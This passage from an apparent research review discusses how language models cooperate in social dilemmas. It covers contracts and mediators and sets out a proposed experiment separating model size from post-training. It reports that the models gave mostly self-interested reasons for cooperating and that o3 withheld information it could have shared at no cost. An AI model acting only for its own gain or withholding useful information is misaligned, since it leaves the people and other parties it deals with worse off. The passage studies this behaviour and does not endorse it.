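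A mediator that plays on the players' behalf can achieve something similar without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both use it, but defects for a player whose partner doesn't. Two players who use it get 2 points each, while a player who defects against someone using it gets only 1. Using the mediator also protects a player from being exploited.

Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation in these experiments. Repetition was much less effective when models faced a variety of partners. In a simulated population where models that earned more became more common, cooperation rose under the mechanisms. In the basic dilemmas, the same selection pressure would favour defectors. The reasons the models gave for their choices were mostly about their own gain, so their cooperation gives little protection to anyone outside the arrangement.

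The models' reasons for cooperating therefore fit the earlier evidence from people, in which intelligence mainly helped to sustain profitable cooperation. But two results don't fit a simple rule that capable models pursue their own gain. Claude cooperated in final rounds and o3 withheld information it could have shared at no loss to itself, though neither model gained anything by doing so. None of the models in these six studies came out after June 2026, so the results may not describe the most capable models now in use.

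### Crossing size with post-training

Released models can't settle how much each factor matters, because companies change several factors at once. Suppose that size and post-training affected cooperation as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training A | 30% | 34% |
| Post-training B | 70% | 74% |

If one company sells only the small model with post-training A, and another sells only the large model with post-training B, the public will see cooperation rates of 30% and 74%. The larger model will look 44 percentage points more cooperative, though size accounts for only 4 of those points. Testing the small model with B and the large model with A would show this.

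A full experiment could work like this:

1. Take four sizes of one base model, all pretrained on the same text.
2. Give each size four kinds of post-training: demonstrations only; demonstrations and human ratings; demonstrations and checked answers in mathematics and programming; and demonstrations and games with shared rewards. Keep the data the same for every size.
3. Repeat each combination three times with different random starting points, since two training runs can produce different models by chance. This makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 models.
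4. Have all 48 models, along with the four base models, play the same games against the same partners, changing the order of the options. Include tasks in which helping is free. Run each test once with direct answers and once with written reasoning.
5. Measure capability separately, and check that each model understands the payoffs.

The possible explanations predict different results. If intelligence itself makes models more cooperative, larger models should cooperate more under every kind of post-training, including the mathematics and programming version, which doesn't reward kindness. If post-training is what matters, cooperation should differ across the four kinds of post-training but change little with model size. If cooperation comes from reasoning, a model should behave differently when it writes out its reasoning, even with the same parameters.

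Increasing a model's size could also strengthen whatever behavior its post-training rewards. Suppose that moving from a small model to a large one lowers cooperation from 40% to 20% under one kind of post-training and raises it from 60% to 80% under another. The average is 50% at both sizes, so a study that pooled the models would find no effect of size, even though size changed cooperation by 20 percentage points in each case. This could explain both the opposite trends at OpenAI and Google and the weak correlation that Yadav and colleagues found. Leibo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a small scale, where a larger network made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

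Capability is harder to vary than size, because nobody can set it directly and post-training changes it too. Researchers could save copies of the same base model at several points during pretraining and give each copy identical post-training. Later copies would be more capable but have the same number of parameters, which would separate capability from size. But they would also have been trained on more human text, and might have learned to cooperate more from it. To check for this, researchers could pretrain another set of models on text with fewer examples of people helping each other. If the more capable models in that set were no more cooperative than the less capable ones, the text would probably be a shared cause of capability and cooperation in ordinary models.

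The checkpoints from Nemotron-Cascade and the models in *CoopShift* cover only parts of this design. Nemotron-Cascade provides several training stages at one size, while the *CoopShift* models differ in developer as well as size. A university team could probably afford the full experiment only with small models, and the results might not hold for much larger ones. A company that already trains several sizes of each base model could extend the experiment to larger models, since it would pay only for the extra post-training and the tests.
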